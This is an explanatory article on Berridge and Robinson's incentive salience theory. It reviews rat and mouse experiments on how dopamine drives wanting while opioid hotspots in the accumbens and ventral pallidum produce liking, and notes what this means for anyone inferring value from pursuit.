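# Wanting and liking: how motivation and pleasure come apart, and what pursuit shows about value

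## What wanting and liking mean, and why they were thought to be one thing

Incentive salience theory is an account, from psychology and neuroscience, of how rewards move people and animals to act. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have developed it since the late 1980s. They hold that one brain system makes a reward attractive and worth working for, which they call "wanting", and that a largely separate system makes it pleasant once it arrives, which they call "liking". In ordinary life the two mostly rise and fall together, and through the 1980s most people who studied reward in the brain treated them as one thing. The theory is best known as an explanation of addiction, but it also bears on the much more general habit of judging what is good for people by what they pursue.

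Some patients with Parkinson's disease show how that habit can fail. The disease destroys nerve cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and doctors treat it with drugs that make up for the loss. Some patients develop compulsions on one class of these drugs, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts the share at 15% or more and lists gambling, shopping, sex, the internet and hobbies among the pursuits. These patients had seemed very unlikely to become addicted to anything, and their compulsions typically decline when the doctor lowers the dose or stops the drug. They do not seem to get any more pleasure from the thing itself once they have it.

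A man in this position might spend every evening at a slot machine that he doesn't much enjoy. Anyone who saw only the hours and money he spent would conclude that he got a great deal out of it, on the assumption that people benefit from whatever they work for. That assumption is usually right, but it fails here because of the medication he was prescribed.

We need three terms to describe what has happened to him. Wanting, or incentive salience, is the motivational pull that a reward or its cue exerts, and dopamine raises it. A cue is a sight, sound, place or thought that has occurred together with a reward and so predicts it, like the jingle of the machine or the street the casino is on. Liking, or hedonic impact, is the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives. Observers can infer it from bodily reactions, such as a baby licking its lips at sugar, or from what people report. Considered desire,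 which Berridge calls cognitive desire, is desire in the everyday sense, for something a person believes to be good or has decided to seek, such as a degree or a sober year.

Any two of these can differ. The man at the slot machine wants to play without much liking it. Wanting differs from considered desire when a person who sincerely means to give up a drug still feels a fierce urge to take it on encountering a cue, sometimes months after the last dose. Liking differs from considered desire when people take a bitter medicine on time, without enjoying it, because they have decided to get well.

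Researchers put quotation marks around "wanting" and "liking" because Berridge and Robinson think that either can occur without the person being aware of it, which the ordinary words don't allow. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe striking evidence for unconscious wanting from the drug researcher Marian Fischman. She let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an infusion into a vein. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too low to produce any feeling they could report or any change she could detect in heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and gave placebo, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they called placebo, but they would not work for actual placebo.

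The evidence for unconscious liking is less direct. In one experiment that Berridge recounts, thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change, but after the happy faces they poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of what they poured and offered to pay more for it. After the angry faces they did less of all three. Berridge takes these opposite effects as the sign of a real emotional reaction, good or bad, that never reached awareness. That is reasonable, but pouring, drinking and offering to pay are better evidence of unconscious wanting, and Robinson and Berridge cite the same experiment as a case of it.

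Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear, disputes the idea that a feeling can go unfelt. He now argues that an emotion is a conscious experience and that a person's own report is the best evidence of one. On his view, the reactions of rats and infants may involve no emotion. Berridge replies that people often misjudge their own minds and invent reasons for choices they made on other grounds. They disagree partly about what to call an emotion, since both distinguish the reaction an observer can measure from the feeling that may accompany it. The rest of the dispute matters a good deal for the theory, because much of its evidence comes from rats. Researchers who infer liking from a rat's face have measured its reaction to a taste, and concluding that the rat feels something like human pleasure requires a further inference.

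With "considered desire" doing the work of the everyday sense, the quotation marks can go. Wanting then always means the pull, felt or unfelt.

The distinction matters most to a learner, meaning any person or machine that infers what someone values from that person's behaviour. A friend choosing a birthday present is a learner, and so is a program that picks the next video from a viewer's past clicks. Learners rely on pursuit, meaning observable seeking such as choosing, working, paying or coming back. Suppose a well-meaning learner gives the man at the slot machine a free evening of play. If he has been playing out of liking or considered desire, the gift is a kindness. If he has been playing out of wanting, the gift surrounds him with cues and does little else for him. He will play all evening either way, so a learner who counts the hours will record a success in both cases. The mistake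 doesn't correct itself, because the only new evidence is more pursuit.

### The brain systems involved

Most of the brain's dopamine-making neurons sit in the midbrain, a small region at the top of the brainstem. Fibres run forward from one cluster of them, the ventral tegmental area, to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the front half of the brain, and to regions connected with it. The dopamine these fibres release is called mesolimbic dopamine, and Berridge and Robinson connect it with wanting. A neighbouring cluster, the substantia nigra, supplies areas more involved in movement, and losing its neurons causes the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease.

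The nucleus accumbens sends much of its output to the ventral pallidum, a smaller structure just behind it, which passes signals on towards the parts of the brain that organise action. Liking depends on sites inside both structures and in a few other places, and on different brain chemicals from wanting. *Evolving Concepts* describes the wanting circuitry as large and robust, and the sites for liking as small, scattered and comparatively fragile. *Addiction, Anhedonia, and Comorbid Mood Disorder*, a review of the clinical literature, links the drive to approach a reward to dopamine. It links the experience of pleasure to the brain's own opioids, which act on the same receptors as morphine, and to its endocannabinoids, which act on the same receptors as cannabis. Because the two systems overlap in the nucleus accumbens, activity there alone doesn't reveal whether a person is enjoying something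 or merely being drawn to it.

### How dopamine came to be called the pleasure chemical

In the early 1950s, James Olds was working with Peter Milner at McGill University in Montreal. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to wherever it had been when the last burst came. Olds and Milner (1954) first formally reported the phenomenon in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. Their rats pressed a lever over and over when the only reward was a brief pulse to the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain.

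Four years later, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported how often rats pressed the pedal. With no current connected, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay under the only opening the rat could look out of, and then five times an hour or fewer. With the current on, 200 presses an hour was a modest rate. Rates of about 5,000 were common when the electrode was towards the back of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and one site in the midbrain produced 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

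Olds worried that this might be a sort of compulsion caused by being in a small box, so he tried other tasks. Hungry rats learned a maze for brain stimulation almost as fast as others learned it for food. The time they took on their first run of the day, before they had received any current, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. In another test, rats could get three more pulses only by crossing a grid that gave their feet an increasingly painful shock. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for the pulses than rats that had gone a day without eating did for food.

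These results damaged the leading theory of the time, which held that all reward is relief from hunger, pain or some other unpleasant drive, because the animals worked hard to add stimulation. The older idea that animals act in pursuit of pleasure regained credibility, and Olds had already written of "pleasure centers" in a 1956 magazine article. Looking back in 2015, Ralph Norgren wrote that Olds and Milner had "brought pleasure into the brain". Some evidence from humans supported this reading, since other researchers had stimulated patients' brains and reported that the patients worked for the current and found it pleasant.

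But Olds had measured only pursuit in his rats. He counted presses, timed runs and recorded how much shock an animal would bear. A rat pressing 5,000 times an hour may be enjoying every pulse, or each pulse may be renewing an urge without satisfying it, and the pedal count would be the same in both cases.

Researchers next looked for the chemical involved. Drugs gave the first hints, because amphetamine made rats press more for stimulation and some tranquillisers made them press much less. For a while the favoured candidate was noradrenaline, a close chemical relative of dopamine. The neuroscientist Roy Wise did much to move attention to dopamine, and his 2008 review, *Dopamine and Reward*, sets out the reasoning. Rats on noradrenaline blockers worked poorly from the first minute, as sluggish animals would, and another experimenter had found that rats unable to make noradrenaline pressed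 less because they were falling asleep. Rats on dopamine blockers began at full speed and then slowed down, much as rats do when their reward is cut.

Wise and his colleagues then ran the test with food. They trained rats to press a lever for pellets and gave them pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. On the first day under the drug, the rats pressed about as much as usual. In later tests they still began normally but stopped earlier each time. A comparison group got no drug, and on test days their presses earned no food. Their presses fell from about 200 to 100, then 50, then 25. The drugged rats' presses declined in a similar pattern, though not by the same amount. Another group received pimozide three times in their home cages without being tested. When they were tested on their fourth dose, they pressed as much as rats on their first.

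The results from that last group rule out the possibility that a build-up of the drug had left the animals too stiff or drowsy to press. The rats had to eat the food under pimozide before their interest in it faded. A colleague, George Fouriezos, had already said of the brain-stimulation experiments that "Pimozide takes the jolts out of the volts," and Wise concluded from the food experiment that the food "was not as enjoyable" under the drug.

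This became the anhedonia hypothesis, named after the psychiatric term for an inability to feel pleasure. It held that blocking dopamine makes rewards lose their pleasantness. How far Wise meant felt pleasure is now disputed. In the 2008 review he says the hypothesis was really about reward as experimenters measure it, and his 1982 definition does refer mainly to "motivational arousal", which pleasure usually accompanies. But the abstract of the same review describes the hypothesis as being about "subjective pleasure", and Berridge quotes an earlier line in which Wise wrote that dopamine signals turn into "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria". Readers therefore had good reason to think he meant pleasure, and this stronger version is the one that spread. Berridge says Wise's "elegant evidence" had mostly convinced him too.

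The pleasure view also made a testable prediction. If mesolimbic dopamine is the pleasure signal, a rat given a drug that blocks dopamine receptors should enjoy sugar less, even when getting it takes no effort, and might begin to react as if it tasted bad. A rat with extra dopamine should enjoy sugar more. Robinson and Berridge point out that several addictive drugs make the dopamine system more responsive with repeated use. On the pleasure view, a long-term user should therefore enjoy each dose more and be content with less, but this is not what happens in addiction.

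Wise's experiments with rats could not distinguish a loss of pleasure from a loss of motivation. A rat that stops pressing the lever after a few pellets may no longer enjoy them, or it may enjoy them as much as before but no longer feel drawn to work for the next. Telling these apart requires measuring pleasure in an animal that has not worked for its reward.

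## How the brain produces liking, and how it is measured

The taste reactivity test measures liking without requiring the animal to do anything to get its reward. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015), the test began in the early 1970s, when Steiner described the faces human infants make at different tastes. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted the method to rats.

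The experimenter implants a thin tube from the top of the rat's head to the inside of its cheek and gives the animal about a week to recover. During the test, a pump sends a solution through the tube, typically one millilitre over one minute, while a camera films the rat's mouth in a mirror under the transparent floor. Someone who doesn't know which drug the rat received then plays the film in slow motion and counts the reactions.

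Sugar mostly brings out liking reactions, in which the rat sticks out its tongue, rhythmically or to one side, and licks its paws. Bitter quinine brings out disgust reactions, such as wide gapes, headshakes and rubbing the chin on the floor. Some movements, like letting the liquid drip from the mouth, count as neutral. Paw licking comes in long bouts while gapes come singly, so the scorer counts every gape but only one paw lick for each five seconds of licking. This keeps the most frequent movements from dominating the score.

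The liquid arrives whether or not the rat wants it, so the rat doesn't have to approach, choose or even swallow anything. In intake and preference tests, however, an animal must go to a food or bottle, start eating or drinking, and keep going, and wanting can affect each of those steps.

Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, the outer part of the hypothalamus, makes rats eat. Hoebel suggested that it does so by making food taste better, which he thought might also help explain why rats press levers for stimulation there. Berridge and Valenstein stimulated the same region and measured both eating and taste reactions. The rats ate more than four times as much food, but their liking reactions to sugar did not increase, and their disgust reactions became, if anything, more frequent. If the researchers had measured only food intake, the results would have seemed to support Hoebel's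 suggestion.

Measuring intake can also fail to detect pleasure. Rats normally gape at a 3% salt solution, but when their bodies run short of salt they seek it out and react to it much as they do to sugar. According to Castro and colleagues, salt-deprived rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a structure deep in the side of the brain, no longer seek the solution or swallow more of it when a pump puts it in their mouths. Their facial reactions still change from disgust to liking.

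### Whether the reactions track pleasure or only sweetness

Several findings suggest that counting how often a rat sticks out its tongue at sugar measures liking, rather than an automatic response to sweetness. Sugar and weak salt water taste quite different, but rats react to both with the same liking movements and prefer both to water. Quinine and very strong salt water also taste different from each other, and both bring out disgust.

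The same taste can also bring out different reactions in the same animal. Hunger increases liking reactions to sugar, and fullness reduces them. If an experimenter gives a rat a new sweet liquid and then injects the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, the rat later gapes at the taste instead of licking its paws. The liquid is still just as sweet, so the reaction must depend on something besides sweetness. It changes with the things that make food more or less pleasant to people.

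Neurons in the ventral pallidum change their firing in a similar way. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* describes recordings in which these neurons fired vigorously when rats tasted sugar but not when they tasted very salty water. After a diuretic left the rats short of salt, the neurons responded to the salty water much as they had to sugar.

Chimpanzees, orangutans, horses and mice share many of these reactions with rats and human infants, which suggests that the reactions come from a common ancestor. This makes it less likely that researchers have mistaken an arbitrary movement of a rat's mouth for a sign of pleasure.

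### Hedonic hotspots

Once Berridge's laboratory could measure liking, it could look for the places in the brain that control liking. A hedonic hotspot is a small site where opioid or similar stimulation increases liking reactions. To find one, the researchers implanted guide tubes in 44 rats, at slightly different points in the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens, the inner side of its outer layer. Through the tubes they injected tiny amounts of DAMGO, a synthetic drug that activates the mu-opioid receptor, the main target of morphine. They stained the brains of other rats for a protein that neurons make when they have recently been activated, and estimated that each injection acted on tissue no more than about half a millimetre away. Each rat therefore gave them one point on a map of how DAMGO affects liking.

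The map contained a hotspot of about one cubic millimetre in the upper front quarter of the medial shell. Castro and colleagues report that DAMGO there tripled liking reactions to sugar. In a coldspot of similar size towards the back, DAMGO reduced these reactions, and elsewhere in the medial shell it had no effect on them. But it raised food intake to between two and eight times its usual level at sites all over the medial shell, including the coldspot. So rats given DAMGO in the coldspot ate far more than usual even though they showed fewer signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar.

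The original experiment measured liking with sugar water and eating with dry laboratory chow, so it did not directly show that rats ate more of a food they liked less. But sugar water is the better test of whether the drug made tastes more pleasant in general, and in the coldspot the drug did not have that effect.

Stimulating another opioid receptor, the kappa type, also separated liking from eating. It raised liking reactions when done in the hotspot but did not consistently increase eating anywhere in the medial shell.

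The ventral pallidum has a hotspot of about 0.8 cubic millimetres in its rear part. Injecting DAMGO there increased rats' liking reactions to sugar by more than 170% and the time they spent eating. At the front of the ventral pallidum, the same drug suppressed both liking reactions and eating. Orexin, a chemical made in the hypothalamus and involved in hunger and arousal, also increased liking reactions at the rear site. It left disgust reactions to quinine unchanged, so it wasn't just making the rats move their mouths more. Bicuculline, which blocks the inhibitory messenger GABA, increased eating throughout the ventral pallidum without changing taste reactions.

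The two hotspots depend on each other to increase liking. When the researchers stimulated either one with DAMGO and blocked opioid receptors in the other, liking did not rise. Stimulating the accumbens hotspot still increased eating, however, even when the pallidal one was blocked. The need for both hotspots helps to explain why Berridge describes liking as more fragile than wanting.

Researchers have also found hotspots in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Activity there often accompanies pleasure, but recordings alone can't show whether it produces the pleasure or only reflects pleasure produced elsewhere. To test this, Castro and Berridge (2017), in *Opioid and orexin hedonic hotspots in rat orbitofrontal cortex and insula*, injected drugs into small sites and looked for a change in liking. Mu-opioid or orexin stimulation raised liking reactions to sugar in the orbitofrontal cortex,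 which lies above the eyes, and in the insula, a fold hidden in the side of the brain. At a third cortical site, the same chemicals reduced liking. The sites where stimulation increased eating only partly overlapped with those where it increased liking. In a later experiment, using light to stimulate neurons in either hotspot doubled the number of liking reactions.

The remaining site on the usual list is the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem. *Affective Neuroscience Of Pleasure* (2008) lists it with the accumbens and the ventral pallidum as a site where opioids or other signals amplify liking for sweetness. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) adds the olfactory tubercle, a structure just below the accumbens that receives signals about smell. It reports that opioids, orexin and muscimol, a drug that mimics GABA, can each raise liking there.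 The laboratory had tested DAMGO at a few points in the tubercle when it first mapped the accumbens and had seen no effect, so a blank area on these maps may mean only that nobody has tested enough points in it.

Most of the mapping comes from this one laboratory, so work from outside it is valuable. In *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026), working mainly in Zurich, report a hotspot towards the front of the accumbens shell in mice. Their finding supports the location, but it is weaker support for the claim about pleasure, because feeding, even on very tasty food, is a form of pursuit.

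The evidence is clearer that added opioids can increase liking than that ordinary liking requires the brain's own opioids. Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018), in *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, injected the endocannabinoid anandamide into the accumbens hotspot. It increased liking, but not when they added naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. Naloxone alone did not change liking, so a rat could apparently enjoy sugar normally without opioid signals at that site. However, Berthoud, Zheng and Shin (2012), in *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, report that a drug blocking only mu-opioid receptors in the accumbens briefly suppressed liking reactions to sugar. The drugs differed, and the injection sites may have too. Both results fit the view that opioids amplify liking, but they conflict on how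 much ordinary liking depends on opioids in the accumbens.

### Damage that turns liking into disgust

The ventral pallidum is necessary for normal liking, though this took decades to establish. In 1962 Teitelbaum and Epstein destroyed the lateral hypothalamus in rats with electric current. The rats stopped eating, and when the experimenters put sweetened milk in their mouths, they resisted it and let it dribble out. This suggested that the lateral hypothalamus was needed for food to taste good.

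Castro and colleagues point out that these lesions were very large by later standards and reached forward into the ventral pallidum. Cromwell and Berridge repeated the work with smaller lesions, using a toxin that kills neurons. Damage to any of several neighbouring areas made rats stop eating, but only damage that included the ventral pallidum made them react to sugar with disgust. Rats with damage confined to the lateral hypothalamus lost the motivation to eat but still liked sugar when it reached their tongues.

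Ho and Berridge later narrowed the critical area to the rear half of the ventral pallidum, where the hotspot lies. Temporarily silencing the neurons there with muscimol, without killing them, also made rats gape at sugar. Castro and colleagues know of no other place in the brain where damage replaces liking with disgust, although muscimol at the back of the accumbens shell also pushes reactions toward disgust.

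### Reactions without a forebrain

A rat can make fewer or different faces at the same taste when it is full or has learned that the taste makes it ill. But the basic movements don't need the forebrain. After a surgeon cuts through the midbrain, disconnecting the forebrain and all its hotspots from the brainstem, a rat still sticks out its tongue at sugar and gapes at quinine. Berthoud and colleagues add that anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the forebrain, make the characteristic face at sweet tastes.

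Berthoud and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the forebrain is not the only area involved in experiencing pleasure. A sceptic could instead conclude that the facial reactions require no experience at all. The reactions can't settle the question, because both views predict the same movements.

Rats with a disconnected forebrain still react to sugar, but they don't react more strongly when they are hungry, and they can't learn to dislike a taste that has made them ill. The brainstem can therefore produce the reactions, but in an intact animal the forebrain adjusts them to the body's needs and to past experience. This is why Castro and colleagues regard the reactions as more than reflexes, and why a change in their number after an injection in the forebrain is informative.

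Berridge argues that we should not demand more proof of feeling from a rat or any other animal than we do from one another. Nobody can be certain what another adult feels, but we accept each other's reports because trusting them is convenient and reasonable. He thinks researchers can instead study an emotional process from outside and find the rules that govern it. His argument is a good answer to anyone who asks for certainty, but the evidence is still weaker for rats, because another adult has a brain like ours and can describe a feeling.

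Much of the theory holds whether or not a feeling accompanies the reaction. It requires a reaction that rises and falls with whatever makes food pleasant and that can change independently of pursuit, and taste reactivity meets both conditions. Whether a feeling accompanies the reaction is easier to test in people, who can rate their own pleasure. The method also requires a taste, so it can't show whether the same sites amplify the pleasure of a drug or of company.

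### The dispute over lick patterns

Another way of measuring liking in rats has given a different answer about dopamine. Rats drink in bursts of five to seven licks a second, with short pauses between bursts. The number of licks in a burst, or burst size, rises with the concentration of sugar, so many researchers take it as a sign of how good the liquid tastes. The number of bursts in a session shows how often the rat starts drinking again, and it also depends on what happens after the rat swallows. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (D'Aquila, 2024) reviews how dopamine-blocking drugs affect both numbers.

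Raclopride, which blocks the D2-like family of dopamine receptors, makes bursts smaller, as diluting the sugar does. The drug therefore appears to make sugar taste weaker or less pleasant, much as Wise's anhedonia hypothesis predicted.

D'Aquila also tracked the number of bursts minute by minute. Raclopride did not delay the rats' first lick, and the number of bursts changed only after a few minutes of contact with the sugar. At high doses it fell, much as lever pressing faded in Wise's rats under pimozide. A drug that blocks the other family, the D1-like receptors, reduced the number of bursts from the start but did not change their size. He concludes that D1-like receptors help start the response, while D2-like receptors are involved in evaluating the reward once the rat is tasting it.

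Castro and colleagues reply that a rat in a lick test has to approach the spout and keep drinking, so less wanting could shorten its bursts of licking even if the sugar tasted as good as before. When the experimenter puts the sugar directly into the rat's mouth, neither blocking dopamine receptors nor destroying the dopamine fibres reduces liking reactions.

To explain the gradual fading that Wise saw, Berridge suggested that each contact with a reward "reboosts" the wanting that its cues produce. D'Aquila replies that, if so, dopamine plays some part in evaluating the reward during contact, even on Berridge's account.

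A comparison by Berthoud and colleagues that involved no dopamine drug gives some independent reason to trust facial reactions over licks. Without such a reason, Castro and colleagues' reply would be circular, because it would trust facial reactions only for fitting the theory. Berthoud and colleagues gave sugar solutions of various strengths to obese rats and to rats that had lost weight after gastric bypass surgery. They counted licks in brief tests and, separately, taste reactions. The two measures gave almost identical results, and both changed with the strength of the sugar. Taste reactivity can therefore detect a weaker sugar solution, so if raclopride made sugar taste diluted, liking reactions should fall. Castro and colleagues report that dopamine blockers don't have this effect. The comparison isn't perfect, because Berthoud and colleagues counted total licks and did not measure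 burst size.

D'Aquila acknowledges limits in his evidence. Nearly all the minute-by-minute studies come from his laboratory, the drugs may also act on the gut, and raclopride did not produce the gradual decline when rats were drinking water. Taste reactivity provides stronger evidence about the pleasantness of the taste itself. It is less relevant to his narrower proposal about what happens after several minutes of drinking, because a typical infusion lasts one minute and the rat makes no effort that it could decide to stop.

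## How dopamine changes wanting and leaves liking alone in animals

Recordings from animals' brains can't settle whether dopamine produces pleasure. Mesolimbic dopamine rises when a rat meets food, a mate or a drug, and often when it meets a cue for one of them. A pleasure signal would rise at these times, but so would a signal that makes the reward attractive or teaches the animal what to expect. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, therefore argue that researchers have to change dopamine and measure wanting and liking separately. Both should change if dopamine produces pleasure, whereas liking should stay the same if dopamine produces only wanting.

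### Removing dopamine

The toxin 6-hydroxydopamine kills the neurons that make dopamine. Rats that lose most of these neurons stop eating and drinking. They can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve with food in front of them unless they are tube-fed. On the pleasure view, they stop eating because food no longer tastes good to them.

In a 1989 study by Berridge, Robinson and a colleague, rats depleted of dopamine stopped eating but still reacted normally to sweet, sour and bitter tastes. This led Berridge and Robinson to propose that dopamine is needed for wanting a reward but not for liking it.

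They later listed the weaknesses of that study. The toxin had destroyed only about 85% of the dopamine on average, and some researchers think the full effects of dopamine loss appear only above 90 or 95%. They had not measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and injecting the toxin into the substantia nigra would have spared many of the fibres that run to the accumbens from the ventral tegmental area. They had also tested only tastes that were new to the rats. The psychologist Jane Stewart suggested that losing dopamine might have cut the brainstem off from the forebrain. A rat might then keep licking its lips at sugar even though its forebrain no longer registered the sugar as pleasant.

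The 1998 experiments dealt with each of these problems. The researchers injected the toxin at a point where the fibres from both clusters of dopamine neurons run close together. They left cereal mash and chow in the cages and excluded any rat that ate either, to test whether liking survives without wanting. Of the 28 rats that received the toxin, 12 still refused all food 17 days after surgery. The researchers kept them alive with a milk mixture pumped into the stomach.

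These 12 rats made as many liking reactions to sugar as rats with normal dopamine. They reacted more to strong sugar than to weak sugar, and quinine disgusted them as much as it disgusted the other rats.

Robinson and Berridge's later review describes these animals as having lost 98 to 99% of their dopamine, but only some of them had. The 12 rats lost an average of 90% in the dorsal striatum, the large structure above the accumbens, and 74% in the accumbens itself. Eight lost more than 98% in the dorsal striatum, but those eight lost an average of 85% in the accumbens. Only three lost more than 99% in both places. The accumbens matters most to the theory, and the claim that liking survives near-total loss of dopamine there rests on those three rats.

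Those three did not differ clearly from normal rats. They made slightly more disgust reactions to the weaker sugar solution, about 3 compared with 1.4 in normal rats, and none to the stronger one. With so few animals, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of pleasure. It is less likely to have missed a large one, especially since the group of eight made more liking reactions than normal rats.

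To test Stewart's suggestion, the researchers gave the rats a sweet mixture they had never tasted and then made them ill with lithium chloride. After three such pairings, both the dopamine-depleted rats and the others reacted to the mixture with disgust. Rats with a surgically disconnected forebrain can't learn this, so the forebrains of the dopamine-depleted rats must still have been controlling their reactions. The three most depleted rats all showed more disgust. Two stopped making liking reactions altogether, while the third made as many as before.

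A third experiment tried to raise liking with diazepam (Valium), a tranquilliser that makes rats react to sugar with more pleasure. It did so in the depleted rats too. In the three most depleted, liking reactions rose from about 5 to 14, although the increase was not statistically significant in such a small group. This is weaker evidence about the forebrain than the learned disgust result, because diazepam seems to make tastes more pleasant by acting on the brainstem.

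The test can detect a loss of pleasure, as it does after damage to the ventral pallidum, so normal scores after a loss of dopamine are informative. Cutting nerves that carry sensation from the mouth also lowers rats' liking reactions to sugar, and it makes them stop eating. Berridge and Robinson point out that most brain damage that stops rats eating also makes food less pleasant to them, so the loss of dopamine is unusual in leaving their liking reactions unchanged.

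Clumsiness doesn't explain the refusal to eat either. Depleted rats groom themselves with licks and paw strokes much like those used in eating, and in some experiments they groom at least as much as normal rats.

The evidence from drugs that block dopamine receptors was less consistent at first. Linda Parker and colleagues reported that pimozide, the drug Wise had given his rats, gradually reduced liking and increased disgust if the taste stayed in the mouth for more than a few minutes. This would have supported the pleasure hypothesis, and it resembles D'Aquila's proposal that dopamine helps an animal evaluate a reward while consuming it. But when Parker's and Berridge's laboratories repeated the work together, they did not find the loss of pleasure. According to Berridge and Robinson, every laboratory that had tried such drugs with taste reactivity came to agree that they do not make tastes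 less pleasant, and by then Wise had also withdrawn his claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure.

### Mice that cannot make dopamine

The toxin kills whole neurons and so removes everything they do, but a genetic mutation can remove dopamine alone. In *Reward without dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) studied mice with a mutation that prevents them from making dopamine. They offered the mice sweet solutions and counted their licks with a sensor. The mutant mice started fewer bouts of licking than normal mice and licked less in total, but they still preferred sweet solutions. Young mutant mice that had never eaten with dopamine in their brains also preferred sugar, so they could not have learned the preference earlier with dopamine's help.

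Cannon and Palmiter concluded that mice do not need dopamine to find sweetness rewarding. They thought mice without dopamine had a general problem with goal-directed behaviour, not one specific to rewards.

These results support the view that liking survives without dopamine, but they are awkward for Berridge and Robinson's 1998 claim that dopamine systems are "necessary for 'wanting' incentives". A mouse that drinks from the sweet spout rather than the plain one is choosing, and choosing is a form of pursuit. It is hard to see why a mouse with no wanting at all would choose anything.

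The mice may not have chosen a spout in advance. A mouse that tries both spouts and keeps licking wherever the taste is good would show a preference even if neither spout attracted it beforehand. This would fit with how rarely these mice began to lick. But the mice did approach the spouts, whereas the poisoned rats did not approach food, so something other than dopamine can get a mouse to a reward. Cannon and Palmiter's results are therefore compatible with the view that dopamine strongly raises wanting, but they are evidence against the view that no animal can pursue anything without it.

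*Dopamine in the Brain*, a review of research on reward and addiction, describes a later experiment that used the same kind of mouse to separate learning from seeking. The mice had to learn which arm of a T-shaped maze held food. The researchers gave some of them caffeine, which made them active without involving dopamine. On another day, the researchers gave the mice L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. The mice now showed that they had learned where the food was, although their brains had contained no dopamine when they learned it. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them.

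This only partly fills a gap in the 1998 experiments, which showed that dopamine-depleted rats could learn to dislike a taste but did not test whether they could learn to like one. Learning where food is is different from learning to like it.

### Raising dopamine

The removal experiments supported the idea of wanting mainly by elimination, after Berridge and Robinson had ruled out clumsiness, lost pleasure and lost learning as reasons for the rats' refusal to eat. The theory also predicts that extra dopamine should increase pursuit without increasing liking. This prediction is riskier, because an animal that works harder for sugar would normally enjoy it more.

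Berridge and Valenstein provided early support by showing that electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat more without making them like sugar more. Berridge and Robinson suggest that the electrode activated the dopamine system but not the brain's liking systems. They contrast this effect with those of ordinary hunger, a need for salt, opioids and diazepam, which all increase both eating and liking reactions.

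But electrical current in the hypothalamus excites many kinds of cell and fibre, and dopamine is only one of the steps that lead to eating. A more precise test requires raising dopamine in one part of the brain.

Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine signalling, directly into the shell of the nucleus accumbens to test whether it would increase the pull of a cue for sugar. This is difficult to measure because a rat might press a lever more often for other reasons. The drug might make the sugar more rewarding when it arrives, the cue might itself act as a small reward for pressing, or the rat might be more active.

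They used a procedure called a transfer test to separate these possibilities. It has three stages:

1. Hungry rats learn that pressing one of two levers sometimes produces a sugar pellet. The other lever does nothing.
2. The experimenters lock the levers. A light comes on for 30 seconds, and when it goes off the rat gets three free pellets. This happens 50 times, so the light becomes a cue for sugar, but the rat has never pressed a lever while it was on.
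3. The levers work again, but no sugar comes. Every few minutes the light comes on whatever the rat is doing.

If the rat presses the sugar lever more when the light is on in the last stage, the light must have made it want sugar. The sugar's taste can't explain the extra pressing because there is no sugar in this stage, and the light can't be rewarding the presses because pressing doesn't turn it on. The second lever shows whether the rat is just pressing everything more.

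The cue increased pressing on the sugar lever even after an injection of plain salt water. Amphetamine strengthened this effect, more so at higher doses. With the drug and the light together, pressing on the sugar lever reached nearly 400% of its no-cue baseline. Pressing on the other lever did not rise during the cue. When the light went off, pressing on the sugar lever fell back to about the level seen without the drug. Wyvell and Berridge interpret this as a sign that amphetamine strengthened a temporary urge that depended on seeing the cue, rather than giving the rats a lasting belief that pressing would be rewarded.

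For a comparison group, lights and pellets had come at unrelated times, so the light predicted nothing, and amphetamine did not increase its effect. Another group learned sounds from speakers on the wall, so the rats could not be pressing the lever merely because they were attracted to a light attached to it. During the sound paired with sugar, these rats pressed the sugar lever more than twice as often after amphetamine as after salt water. Amphetamine had no effect during a sound that had never come before sugar.

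Wyvell and Berridge measured liking in other rats, using the same drug doses. They put a mixture of sugar and quinine into the rats' mouths because a bittersweet taste brings out both liking and disgust, so either could rise or fall. Amphetamine did not increase liking reactions. If anything, they tended to fall as the dose rose, and the rats shook their heads more at the middle dose. All of the doses had strengthened the effect of the cue, so they were large enough to affect behavior.

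Most of the injections landed towards the back of the inner shell, which weakens this evidence. Berridge's laboratory later made a finer map with DAMGO and found the hedonic hotspot towards the front, so amphetamine might have failed to raise liking because so little of it reached the hotspot. The failure had been more striking because the laboratory had already found that morphine increased liking at what seemed to be the same site. A better test would use an animal with extra dopamine at the front as well as the back.

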